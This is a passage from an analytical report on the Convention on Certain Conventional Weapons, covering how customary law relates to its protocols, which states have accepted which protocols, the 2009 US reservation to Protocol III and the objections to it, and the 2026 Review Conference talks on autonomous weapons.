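A state outside Protocol III may not burn a village to kill its inhabitants, but it may drop incendiary bombs on a barracks inside a town if its commander reasonably judges that the harm to civilians will not be excessive. Protocol III prohibits all such attacks from the air, whatever the commander's judgement. Switzerland made this point in its 2010 objection to the US reservation, which described the protocol's provisions on these attacks as specific rules that "replace and strengthen" the general obligations.

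### How far custom fills the gaps

If customary law already required what the protocols require, it would matter little which ones a state had accepted. There is some evidence that it does. The 1980 working group recorded that the Convention and its protocols included "certain provisions restating existing international obligations". When Sweden accepted Protocol IV, it declared that using lasers to blind soldiers permanently was contrary to the existing ban on unnecessary suffering. A 2005 ICRC study of customary law listed bans on undetectable fragments and blinding lasers as custom. If the study is right, the enemy in the coalition example could not lawfully use blinding lasers against the South Korean soldiers.

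The working group described the protocols as consisting "primarily of new prohibitions or restrictions". When the United States signed in 1982, it likewise called the rules "new contractual rules", except for those that restated existing law, and said the new rules would bind only states that accepted them. A government that did not accept a protocol could make the same argument in its own defence.

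The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitration tribunal, had to decide how much of the law on mines was customary. Eritrea and Ethiopia fought a war from 1998 to 2000, and each accused the other of misusing landmines and booby-traps. Neither the CCW, nor either version of Protocol II, nor the Ottawa Convention was in force between them. In its *Partial Award* (2004) on fighting along the central front, the commission therefore applied customary law. It held that the treaties on mines were too recent, and state practice too "varied and episodic", for any of them to count as custom during the war. It made an exception for elements of the original Protocol II, such as the duty to record minefields and the ban on indiscriminate use.

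In the same case, the tribunal applied most of the content of the Geneva Conventions to fighting that took place before Eritrea joined them in August 2000, because the conventions had largely become custom. It also treated most of Additional Protocol I as custom. Neither side had disputed these rules, and the tribunal would have placed the burden of proof on a side that did. The award is limited evidence of the customary law on mines, because the two governments argued that law only briefly and custom may have developed since 2000. Still, it shows that a tribunal can readily accept the general laws of war as custom while rejecting most of the specific rules on a weapon.

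Technical standards are especially unlikely to become customary law. Armies may come to agree that they should be able to find their mines again, but practice alone is unlikely to produce the exact detection and self-destruction standards of the amended Protocol II. It is also unlikely to produce duties to file annual reports or help pay for clearance on another state's land. Such duties depend on a written text and a record of which states have accepted it.

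Customary law therefore comes closest to replacing Protocols I and IV. A state that does not accept Amended Protocol II or Protocol V avoids obligations that customary law is unlikely to impose.

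## How many states have accepted each protocol

By 18 March 2025, 121 of the Convention's 128 parties had accepted Protocol I, but only 99 had accepted Protocol V. The party counts in the table are UNODA's for that date and match the official treaty lists.

| Text | Parties | Share of parties | Pairs with both bound | Pair coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol I (undetectable fragments, 1980) | 121 | 95% | 7,260 | 89% |
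| Protocol II, original (mines, 1980) | 96 | 75% | 4,560 | 56% |
| Protocol II, amended (mines, 1996) | 107 | 84% | 5,671 | 70% |
| Protocol III (incendiary weapons, 1980) | 117 | 91% | 6,786 | 83% |
| Protocol IV (blinding lasers, 1995) | 111 | 87% | 6,105 | 75% |
| Protocol V (explosive remnants, 2003) | 99 | 77% | 4,851 | 60% |
| Amendment on civil wars (2001) | 90 | 70% | – | – |

### Pair coverage

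A protocol generally binds a party only in wars against states that have also accepted it, so the number of acceptances overstates how widely it applies. Pair coverage is the share of all pairs of parties in which both have accepted the protocol.

A group of *n* parties contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 128 parties form 8,128 pairs. If *k* of them have accepted a protocol, it binds both sides in *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. For Protocol V, that is 99 × 98 / 2 = 4,851 pairs, or 60% of the total. Pair coverage is close to the square of the share of parties that have accepted a protocol, so protocols differ more in pair coverage than in number of parties. Protocol V has 18% fewer parties than Protocol I but covers 33% fewer pairs. The table gives no pair coverage for the 2001 amendment because it concerns civil wars, in which a government fights rebels rather than another party.

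Protocol II, which covers mines, has an original and an amended version. In 6,745 pairs of parties (83%), the two have accepted at least one version in common. In another 276 pairs, such as Cuba and South Korea, one party has accepted only the original and the other only the amended version, so they probably have no treaty rules on mines between them.

Some pairs of states count as covered by a protocol although they disagree about whether it applies between them. In March 2018 the United States extended its refusal of treaty relations with Palestine to Protocol V. Palestine replied a year later that it would exercise its rights and honour its obligations towards every party. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* reproduces both notes.

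When the United States accepted Protocol III in 2009, it reserved the right to use incendiary weapons against military targets among civilians where it judged other weapons would do more harm. Sixteen European states objected, most of them on the ground that the reservation was incompatible with the protocol's object and purpose. The United Kingdom said it would not object if the reservation covered only targets such as biological weapons facilities, which need high heat to destroy the toxins. None of these states refused to treat the protocol as in force with the United States, but Norway and Sweden said the United States could not benefit from its reservation. Their notes are in the United Nations table of acceptances. Pair coverage includes the pairs these states form with the United States, even though the governments disagree about one of the protocol's main prohibitions.

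### Which combinations states have accepted

Counting the states that have accepted every protocol requires comparing the lists of parties, because the totals for each protocol are not enough. The main lists are the United Nations table for the 1980 protocols, the United Nations lists for the amended Protocol II and for Protocol V, and the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocole additionnel à la Convention sur l'interdiction ou la limitation de l'emploi* for Protocol IV. The Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake het verbod of de beperking van het gebruik van bepaalde* (2014), an issue of the Dutch treaty series, lists the parties to each 1980 protocol separately. The next table counts a state as having accepted Protocol II if it has accepted either version.

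| Protocols accepted | Parties | Selections |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 85 | All |
| Four | 18 | All but V (14), all but IV (2), all but II (2) |
| Three | 20 | I, II and III (6); I, III and IV (4); six others (10) |
| Two | 5 | II and V (2), I and II (2), II and IV (1) |

Two-thirds of the parties have accepted all five protocols, although a state needs to accept only two to join. Of these 85 parties, 69 have accepted both versions of Protocol II, 14 have accepted only the amended version, and Cuba and Lesotho have accepted only the original. So 83 parties have accepted all five protocols in their current form. Of those 83, 74 (58% of all parties) have also accepted the amendment on civil wars.

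States have used 15 of the 26 possible combinations. No party has chosen only Protocols I and IV, which would be the least demanding way to join. The five parties that have accepted just two protocols all chose some version of the rules on mines:

- Burundi and Côte d'Ivoire have the original Protocol II and Protocol V.
- Malawi has Protocol I and the original Protocol II.
- Monaco has Protocol I and the amended Protocol II.
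- Morocco has both versions of Protocol II, and Protocol IV.

Among states that accepted three protocols, there is more sign that some avoided demanding rules. Algeria, Antigua and Barbuda, Kazakhstan and Singapore accepted Protocols I, III and IV. They did not accept the protocols on mines and explosive remnants, the two subjects on which the Convention can require a party to clear land and report on its work. Nine parties have accepted neither version of Protocol II: these four, Bahrain, Palestine, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. All nine joined in 2007 or later. Some of them, including Algeria and Qatar, are still restricted in their use of mines because they belong to the stricter Ottawa Convention.

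The totals are weak evidence that states prefer undemanding protocols. Protocol I requires the least and has the most parties, while Protocol V requires costly work and has the fewest of the current texts. But Protocol V is the newest, and 20 of the 29 Convention parties that have not accepted it joined before it existed. Protocol IV and the far more demanding amended Protocol II make a fairer comparison, because states adopted them less than seven months apart. Protocol IV has only four more parties than the amended Protocol II. Twelve states have accepted Protocol IV without the amended Protocol II, and eight have done the reverse.

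Only 12 pairs of parties, such as Burundi and Singapore, have no protocol in common. If the two versions of Protocol II count as different texts, the number rises to 31, still fewer than one pair in 250, with the addition of pairs such as Côte d'Ivoire and Türkiye. More often, two parties share some protocols but not the one that matters in a particular war. Israel and Palestine, for example, have only Protocol I in common, and Israel disputes that they share even that one.

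### Parties that seem to fall short of the minimum

The United Nations table of the three 1980 protocols shows eight parties as having accepted only one of them, and it omits Cameroon and the Dominican Republic, which are also parties. All ten still met the two-protocol minimum because they accepted later texts, which the United Nations lists separately.

| Party | 1980 protocols | Later texts |
|---|---|---|
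| Bahrain | III | IV, V |
| Burundi | II | V |
| Cameroon | None | Amended II, IV, V |
| Côte d'Ivoire | II | V |
| Dominican Republic | None | Amended II, IV, V |
| Monaco | I | Amended II |
| Morocco | II | Amended II, IV |
| Senegal | III | Amended II, V |
| South Korea | I | Amended II, V |
| Türkiye | I | Amended II, IV |

For almost ten months in 1998, only one of the Convention's protocols bound Monaco: Protocol I, which bans undetectable fragments. Monaco had joined in August 1997 by accepting Protocol I and the amended Protocol II, and the Convention took effect for it the following February. The amended protocol did not enter into force for any state until December 1998.

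### How membership grew

The table counts today's parties by the date they deposited their instruments. The last column gives the average number of new parties per year since the previous row.

| End of year | Parties | New parties a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 29 | – |
| 1995 | 56 | 6.8 |
| 2000 | 83 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 100 | 3.4 |
| 2010 | 114 | 2.8 |
| 2017 | 125 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 128 | 0.4 |

In the 1980s many developing countries thought the Convention was not worth ratifying, according to Mathews, and several militarily significant states did not want its rules. No state joined between August 1989 and January 1992. Membership then almost doubled in four years, as landmine casualties drew attention to the Convention and its parties prepared for their first Review Conference. Fourteen states joined in 1995 alone, including the United Kingdom and the United States. Some of the growth came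 from the break-up of states that had already ratified. Eight of today's parties succeeded to the membership of Czechoslovakia or Yugoslavia.

States could choose among the protocols throughout this period, so that choice cannot explain why so few joined the Convention in the 1980s and so many in the 1990s, though it may have made joining easier for some. Even with this choice, no state joined between August 2017 and September 2022, and only Malawi, Singapore, and Trinidad and Tobago have joined since.

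Later members have accepted fewer protocols. Of the 100 states that had joined by the end of 2005, 73 now have all five, compared with 12 of the 28 that joined afterwards. The difference is especially large for the amended Protocol II, which 9 of the first 100 have not accepted, compared with 12 of the 28. A United Nations draft for the 2006 Review Conference gives a provisional count of 86 parties to that protocol, when the Convention had 100 parties. The protocol has gained 21 parties since then, but its share of the membership has fallen from 86% to 84%.

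This pattern is consistent with the idea that letting states choose protocols attracts states that would have refused to accept them all, but it does not prove it. Some of the 28 might have accepted every protocol if required to, and the earlier members have had longer to add protocols.

### Who is outside, and who has the weapons

Sixty-seven of the 193 members of the United Nations are not parties to the Convention, including four that signed but never ratified it. Among the 67 are Indonesia, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Egypt, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Viet Nam and Iran, each with about 90 million people or more. North Korea, Malaysia, Myanmar, Syria and Thailand are also not parties. If pair coverage were calculated over every pair of states among the 193 members, the Holy See and Palestine, it would fall from 89% to 38% for Protocol I and from 60% to 26% for Protocol V.

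Many recent wars have taken place in countries outside the Convention, including major wars since 2011 in Ethiopia, Libya, Myanmar, Sudan, Syria and Yemen. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which fought each other in 2020, are also outside it. But Russia and Ukraine have each accepted all six texts, as have India and Pakistan. Pair coverage gives each of these pairs the same weight as Iceland and Liechtenstein, which have no armies.

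The largest military powers have accepted more of the Convention than its overall membership would suggest. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have accepted all six texts and the amendment on civil wars. The United Kingdom did so only in May 2024, when it joined Protocol V.

The most important gaps are among states with strong armed forces that are not permanent members of the Security Council. Only eleven parties have not accepted Protocol III, but they include Israel, South Korea and Türkiye. Their absence matters far more than that of Monaco or Malawi, because all three have large air forces and the protocol's strictest rule concerns incendiary weapons dropped from aircraft. Israel and Türkiye are also outside Protocol V, as is Japan. It hardly matters which seven parties have not accepted Protocol I, because probably no state had the weapon it bans.

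Accepting a protocol may also change less than it appears to. When China and Russia accepted the amended Protocol II, both postponed its standards for detectable and self-destructing mines. Lists of parties counted them in full even though they had not yet taken on some of the protocol's most expensive duties. Those postponements have ended, but some states are still not bound by every protocol in civil wars. Mali and Pakistan have accepted all six texts, and both have fought long insurgencies at home. Neither is among the 90 states listed in the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Amendement à l'article premier de la Convention sur l'interdiction ou la limitation*, so the treaty text does not apply Protocol III's limits on incendiary weapons to those conflicts.

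## Why states leave protocols out, and whether they accept them later

Governments seldom explain why they leave a protocol out. The United States explained its choices because its president needs the Senate's consent to ratify a treaty and must tell senators which parts he wants to accept.

When the United States signed the Convention in April 1982, it reserved the right to choose among the protocols under Article 4(3) and to attach reservations when it ratified, according to its statement in the United Nations table of acceptances. Government reviews then took twelve years. In May 1994 President Bill Clinton asked the Senate to approve the Convention with Protocols I and II only. His *Message from the President of the United States* (1994) came with a letter from Secretary of State Warren Christopher assessing each protocol.

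The United States could easily accept Protocol I because it had no weapons that injure with undetectable fragments and did not want any. Christopher wrote that the ban "in no way constrains U.S. military options". Protocol II, on mines, was "essentially a Western proposal" that mostly codified what American and other Western forces already did.

The difficulty was Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, particularly its ban on dropping them from the air on military targets among civilians. Christopher gave the example of a chemical or biological weapons facility that American forces might need to burn so that the attack did not release dangerous substances over people living nearby. He recommended further study of the protocol, without rejecting it, and suggested that the United States accept the other two protocols in the meantime.

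This is unusually direct evidence that a state chose the protocols that would change its conduct least. Christopher presented the lack of change as a reason to ratify, but he and Clinton also wanted to influence future rules. As a party, the United States could lead negotiations on a stricter mines protocol and press other countries to stop exporting anti-personnel mines. Congress had urged ratification in two defence laws in 1992 and 1993. The Convention took effect for the United States on 24 September 1995, nineteen days before the Review Conference in Vienna adopted Protocol IV. In 1999 the United States accepted the stricter amended Protocol II.

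The United States might have joined the Convention even if it had been required to accept every protocol. The Convention has no rules on reservations, as the State Department noted in its analysis for the Senate. The United States could therefore have accepted all three protocols in 1995 and excluded the part of Protocol III that it disliked. It accepted Protocol III with a reservation of this kind on 21 January 2009, along with Protocols IV and V. Because it could choose among protocols, it was able to put off that decision for almost fourteen years.

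### The US reservation to Protocol III

The 2009 reservation concerns Articles 2(2) and 2(3) of the protocol, which ban air-dropped incendiary weapons against military targets among civilians and set conditions for ground-launched ones. The reservation replaces both rules by allowing American forces to use incendiary weapons on such targets "where it is judged" that these would cause fewer casualties and/or less collateral damage than other weapons. American forces must still take all feasible precautions.

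If an enemy made biological weapons in a laboratory in the middle of a city, ordinary bombs might spread the germs or toxins across the neighbourhood, whereas the intense heat of an incendiary bomb would destroy them. Article 2(2) forbids using the incendiary bomb even if it would save thousands of civilians, but the American reservation permits it. The American argument is strong in a case like this because following the protocol's rule could result in more civilian deaths than it prevents.

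However, the reservation applies to any military target, including a barracks or a bridge, and not only to laboratories. It also covers ground-launched weapons, although the concerns Christopher described in 1994 were about air-dropped ones. The words "and/or" seem to allow an attack that would do less damage to buildings but kill just as many people. The United States added an understanding that others may judge a commander's decision only on the information reasonably available at the time.

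The sixteen objections and the United Kingdom's conditional one all reached the United Nations between 1 and 5 February 2010. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that does not object to a reservation within twelve months of being notified of it is considered to have accepted it. This rule probably explains the timing.

Most of the objecting governments argued that the reservation undermined the protocol's central rules:

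- Austria considered the affected obligations essential to the purpose of the treaty.
- Belgium feared that the reservation could deprive the protocol of any useful effect.
- Finland noted that the reservation kept the duty to take precautions but dropped the condition that the target be clearly separated from civilians.
- France complained that the reservation removed the ban in Article 2(2) and altered the exception in Article 2(3).
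- Germany accepted that the United States meant to reduce casualties, but objected to leaving the application of the rules to a commander's discretion.
- The Netherlands argued that Article 2(3) was a compromise, which the reservation upset by widening the exception.

According to Denmark and the United Kingdom, the United States had told other governments that the reservation had a narrow purpose and was necessary for targets such as biological weapons facilities. Denmark welcomed this explanation but still objected to the "broad and general formulation". Finland was not fully satisfied by it, and France wrote that American assurances could not guarantee the protection of civilians. These governments had good reason to examine the wording, because explaining a reservation to allies does not amend it, and a later American government could rely on the text.

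Protocol III nevertheless remains in force between the United States and all sixteen objecting states. Under Article 20(4)(b) of the Vienna Convention, an objection does not stop a treaty from applying between two states unless the objecting state clearly says so, and all but Denmark expressly said that the protocol should still apply. If they had blocked it, they would have lost the rest of the protocol in their relations with the United States, including the ban on attacking civilians with incendiary weapons. Ten of the sixteen were NATO allies of the United States and unlikely to fight it. The objections probably mattered more as a public defence of the rule than for their practical effect.

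For most of these states, objecting made little legal difference. Under Article 21(3) of the Vienna Convention, when a state objects to a reservation but lets the treaty apply, the provisions the reservation covers do not apply between the two states "to the extent of the reservation". The United States therefore keeps most of what it wanted. Norway and Sweden tried to avoid this result by denying the United States the benefit of its reservation, and Finland declared the reservation "without legal effect" between them. The United States could reply that it never agreed to Protocol III without the reservation. The Vienna Convention forbids reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, but it does not specify whether a state that makes such a reservation is bound by the treaty without it.

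China and Russia did not object to the exception, so in a war with the United States either could rely on it too, for targets in American towns.

### Other reservations and declarations

A state that accepts a protocol can still attach reservations to it. The United Nations list for the amended Protocol II includes several more examples. The United States reserved the right to use certain explosive devices to destroy food or drink that enemy forces might consume, and it added nine understandings. Canada kept the right to use and transfer a small number of prohibited mines for training and testing. Russia declared that the marked state border can count as the marking for one side of a minefield in places where armed people often try to cross or where Russia cannot deploy troops.

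Such statements can also add to a state's commitments. Hungary gave up the nine-year delay the amended protocol allowed and announced that it would destroy all its anti-personnel mines by the end of 2000. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use* reproduces declarations by seventeen states on Protocol IV, which bans blinding lasers. Sixteen of them extend the protocol beyond the wars the Convention originally covered, for instance to peacetime or civil wars. The seventeenth, by the United States, repeats its view of how to judge commanders.

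A list of parties to a protocol does not show their reservations. The United States and Singapore are both parties to Protocol III, but the United States has a reservation that makes an exception for air-dropped incendiaries, while Singapore accepted the protocol in 2023 without a reservation.

### Six other choices

The other six states in this table gave much less explanation than the United States, and their reasons are mostly a matter of inference.

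| State | Joined | Accepted on joining | Accepted later | Still left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1988 | I, II | IV and amended II (1998), III (2002), V (2006) | – |
| United Kingdom | 1995 | I, II, III | IV and amended II (1999), V (2024) | – |
| Israel | 1995 | I, II | IV and amended II (2000) | III, V |
| United States | 1995 | I, II | Amended II (1999), III, IV and V (2009) | – |
| South Korea | 2001 | I, amended II | V (2008) | III, IV |
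| Türkiye | 2005 | I, amended II, IV | – | III, V |
| Singapore | 2023 | I, III, IV | – | II (both versions), V |

France took more than fourteen years to accept Protocol III, and accepted two newer texts first. In a declaration of July 2002 that suggests what had troubled it, France accepted the rules in Article 2 only so far as they do not imply that an air attack is more likely to be indiscriminate than any other attack. The United Kingdom had made nearly the same statement in 1995. Both governments disagreed with the apparent reason for treating aircraft more strictly, but neither claimed an exception to the ban, so France could object to the US reservation without contradicting itself.

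Israel joined on 22 March 1995, two days before the United States, and accepted the same two protocols. It has since accepted the later rules on mines and lasers, but not Protocol III. Its declarations on joining cover civil wars, liberation movements, the use of plastic in weapons, how minefields are recorded and how commanders are judged, but not incendiary weapons. Israel relies heavily on air power and has often fought in densely populated places, so its reasons for leaving out Protocol III were probably military, like those of the United States.

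South Korea's choice is harder to explain. It accepted Protocol V in January 2008, a year before the United States did, but has never accepted Protocol IV, which requires far less. Fear of North Korea does not explain this well, because the protocols would generally not apply in a war between the two. Accepting Protocols III and IV would mainly stop South Korea from transferring blinding lasers and limit its use of lasers and incendiary weapons against other parties.

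Türkiye signed the convention in March 1982 and ratified it 23 years later. Unlike South Korea, it accepted Protocol IV, but it left out Protocols III and V and has accepted no more protocols since. When Türkiye ratified, Protocol V had been adopted only fifteen months earlier and was not yet in force. That may explain why Türkiye left it out in 2005, but not why it still hasn't accepted it.

The United Kingdom accepted every available protocol when it joined the Convention, but took more than twenty years to accept the newest, Protocol V. In November 2023 the Foreign Secretary presented it to Parliament in the government paper *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (2023), which contains the protocol's text but does not explain the delay. The United Kingdom deposited its consent on 13 May 2024, according to the United Nations list for Protocol V. No state that belonged to the Convention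 when the parties adopted Protocol V has accepted it since.

Singapore accepted the rules on incendiary weapons but not those on mines, the opposite of the United States' choice in 1995. It is also not a party to the Ottawa Convention, so no treaty specifically on mines restricts it. Its declarations address many of the same points as Israel's and do not explain the choice.

### How many states went back for what they left out

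France and the United States joined with the protocols they could accept and added the rest later, as Article 4(4) allows at any time. Supporters of optional acceptance can argue from such cases that making it easier to join leads to fuller acceptance over time, but Israel, South Korea and Türkiye have not accepted Protocol III after 20 to 30 years.

The dates on which states deposited their consents can be used to check this for the whole membership. The United Nations lists, including the United Nations Treaty Collection's list for Protocol IV, give the dates for the later texts. To separate the original protocols, the count also uses the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol on non-detectable fragments (Protocol I)* and *Protocol on prohibitions or restrictions on the use of mines, booby traps*. Where the Dutch and United Nations records disagree, the count uses the United Nations records.

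A state counts here as having joined with a partial set if it left out at least one protocol that the parties had already adopted. Either version of Protocol II is enough for the rules on mines, since many newer members skipped the 1980 version simply because a better one existed. Of the 128 parties, 43 joined with a partial set. Only 4 of the 53 states that joined before the adoption of Protocol IV in October 1995 did so, compared with 16 of the next 40 and 23 of the 35 that joined after the adoption of Protocol V in November 2003. Newer members also had to accept more protocols to have a full set.

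Of the 43 states, 19 later accepted at least one of the protocols they had left out, and 14 of those accepted all of them. Ten of the 19 made their first addition in less than five years. The Philippines took eleven months and Benin thirty years. The other 24 states have accepted none of the protocols they left out.

The table compares these late additions with acceptances by states that had joined before a protocol existed.

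| Protocol | States that left it out on joining | Of these, accepted it later | States that joined before it existed | Of these, accepted it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (undetectable fragments) | 7 | 0 | – | – |
| II, either version (mines) | 12 | 3 | – | – |
| III (incendiary weapons) | 13 | 2 | – | – |
| IV (blinding lasers) | 26 | 10 | 53 | 52 |
| V (explosive remnants) | 16 | 7 | 93 | 73 |

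States later accepted a protocol they had left out in 22 of 74 cases, or 30%. Most of these cases involved Protocols IV and V. Only France and the United States later accepted one of the three 1980 protocols in its original form. Benin, Gabon and Jordan, which had left out the original Protocol II on mines, later accepted the amended version instead.

Even these figures probably overstate how often partial members gradually accept more protocols. Six of the ten states that added Protocol IV had joined the Convention before that protocol entered into force in July 1998. Their parliaments may have approved the Convention with its three original protocols before the fourth was ready, so these states may never have decided against it. If a protocol counts as available only once it is in force, the number of states with partial sets falls from 43 to 32, and only 11 of them added a protocol they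 had left out.

Parties have been much more willing to accept new protocols than ones they declined on joining. Every state that belonged to the Convention before Protocol IV was adopted has accepted it, except Laos. The four early members that had accepted only some of the earlier protocols all accepted Protocol IV, though Benin waited until 2019. Similarly, 51 of the 57 states that were already parties accepted the amended Protocol II. Some of the difference is unsurprising, because a state that declines a protocol on joining has often examined it and found a reason to refuse. Each new protocol also gives every government a chance to decide afresh, after negotiations open to the parties.

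States that accepted only some of the available protocols when they joined were less likely to accept new ones later. Of the 73 states that joined before Protocol V existed and accepted every protocol then available, 61 (84%) later accepted Protocol V, compared with 12 of the 20 (60%) that had accepted only some. The difference is larger for acceptance of all five protocols. Of the 85 states that accepted everything available when they joined, 72 (85%) now have all five, compared with 13 of the 43 (30%) that did not.

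Time explains only part of this gap. Fourteen states have joined without accepting all the protocols since the start of 2009, and only Palestine has later accepted one it had left out. Of the other thirteen, all but Malawi and Singapore have been parties for more than seven years, which is longer than most of the states that added protocols took to do so.

The mine protocols provide better evidence of gradual deepening. Fifteen states joined the Convention after its parties had adopted a stricter version of Protocol II in 1996, but at first accepted only the original version. Nine of them later accepted the amended version, taking on stricter limits on weapons they had already agreed to restrict. Portugal did so after two years and Mauritius after twenty-two.

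States also tend to add several protocols at once. Gabon joined in October 2007 with Protocols I and III and accepted the other three on one day in September 2010. Benin added no protocols for thirty years, then accepted the same three on one day in September 2019. The United States also accepted several together in 2009. This looks more like governments reviewing their commitments and accepting outstanding protocols together than growing more comfortable with the treaty.

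The dates do not prove that membership caused any of these decisions. Some states may have planned from the start to accept a protocol after completing their own reviews, and the US administration told the Senate in 1994 that it would keep studying Protocol III. Benin, in 2019, was the last party to accept a protocol that it had left out when it joined.

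## Who makes new protocols, and why states that may stay out still block them

Each party to the Convention chooses which protocols bind it. In practice, it can also veto new protocols for everyone. In November 2026, Russia used this veto to stop a majority of states from opening negotiations on a protocol on autonomous weapons, although Russia could have declined to accept any protocol that resulted.

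### What Article 8 provides

Article 8 has different rules for amending a protocol and for making a new one. Only parties bound by a protocol may adopt amendments to it, so Israel and South Korea, which have never accepted Protocol III, could not vote down stricter rules on incendiary weapons. A new protocol must deal with weapons that no protocol yet covers, and every party to the Convention takes part in making it. The article also provides for "the full participation of all States represented at the conference", so Iran, which has never joined the Convention, could in principle help write a new protocol.

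If a party proposes a new protocol and a majority of the parties (65 of the present 128) agree, the Secretary-General must call a conference, but a majority cannot adopt the protocol there. The conference adopts any protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus. A lawyer could argue that "manner" refers only to adoption at a conference, not to the voting rule. The default in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would then apply, which is a two-thirds vote unless two-thirds of the states present choose another rule. The parties have never adopted a protocol by such a vote. They adopted Protocol IV at their first Review Conference and Protocol V at an annual meeting, both by consensus.

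Under consensus, the chair proposes a decision and declares it adopted if no state formally objects. The parties also decide procedure by consensus, so one state can hold up a meeting before it discusses any weapon. In November 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting only if the meeting restricted the role of observers, and the parties met informally instead. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes this as part of a wider use of consensus to block work on autonomous weapons, incendiary weapons and other subjects. The formal limit on who may amend Protocol III therefore protects the protocol less than Article 8 suggests, because the parties also need consensus to discuss it at their regular meetings.

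A state that intends to stay out of a protocol has the most power over it before the parties adopt it, when that state can veto any text. After adoption, only states that accept the protocol may amend it, and they can tighten it without the consent of states that don't.

### The talks on autonomous weapons before November 2026

Autonomous weapons are systems that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The parties have discussed them for more than a decade. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties and works by consensus.

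Russia and the United States resisted firm language from early on. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that campaigns for a treaty, reported in *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* that both objected in 2019 to describing human control as a critical issue, and that Russia also objected to the idea that the group might develop parts of a framework of rules. *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023), by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, similarly complained that most states began the group's May 2023 session by asking for prohibitions and regulations, but all of them finally settled for the position of the most reluctant.

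The group's instructions nevertheless became somewhat more specific. In December 2021 the Review Conference told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In November 2023 the parties asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument that would be (United Nations, 2025).

The experts met formally for thirty days on the 2023 task, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. He wrote a draft in 2024 and revised it after each round of comments. On the last day, 4 September 2026, the outcome was still unclear, and Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for Reuters that diplomats doubted the group would agree on anything.

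The group did adopt a report. Its elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirm that the laws of war apply. They also call for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and clear responsibility. In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result" when he presented it the following week, but Austria's delegate said a few delegations had brought in far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Both statements are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting for the November conference.

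Austria told the same meeting that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. China wanted a "mutually acceptable" mandate. The United Kingdom wanted one that would preserve the previous week's consensus. Russia supported a new mandate for the experts but said the group should remain a forum for discussion.

There were procedural problems here too. Reaching Critical Will reported that the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate. At the opening of the 2026 preparatory meeting, Russia accepted the rules of procedure on condition that non-governmental organisations spoke only on their specialities and did not accuse any party of anything. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate said the decision to confirm the rules would otherwise be "null and void".

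### The Seventh Review Conference

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons had high hopes for the conference. In August 2026 the United Nations and the ICRC jointly called it "the clearest path available" to binding rules, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Before the delegates met, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

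The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. According to *Killer robots* (2026), a report by the American public broadcaster NPR, Russia immediately delayed it by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. By contrast, the ICRC wanted states to draft binding rules within a year, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

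The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened to it. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The decisive talks took place behind closed doors, so the details of the drafts come largely from that account, but news agencies and broadcasters confirm the outcome.

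| Time | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Work towards a "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
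| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The proposal for a "framework protocol" lasted only a few hours. The protocol would have specified and codified the existing laws of war as they apply to these weapons, set out measures to implement them, and developed further rules "where appropriate". According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know what the term meant or how such a text would fit under the Convention, which is already a framework with protocols attached. It most likely meant a protocol of general principles to which states could add stricter rules later. That would have repeated the CCW's design within one of its own protocols. It would also have made the rule on amendments more important, since the protocol's parties could have added those stricter rules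 without the agreement of other states.

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 draft. The second objection is striking because the Convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". At about 4:30, delegates reached an agreement that gives them until 2028 to produce an instrument, which may or may not be binding.

Press reports divided the blame differently. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker text to large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. A Swissinfo report quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) named the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate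 for a binding ban. Løvold's headline blames both countries, but only Russia appears in the account of the last two hours. It is hard to know whether the United States would have blocked the 2:00 draft on its own. Under consensus it did not have to decide, because one objection is enough to block a text, and other governments that share the objection can stay silent.

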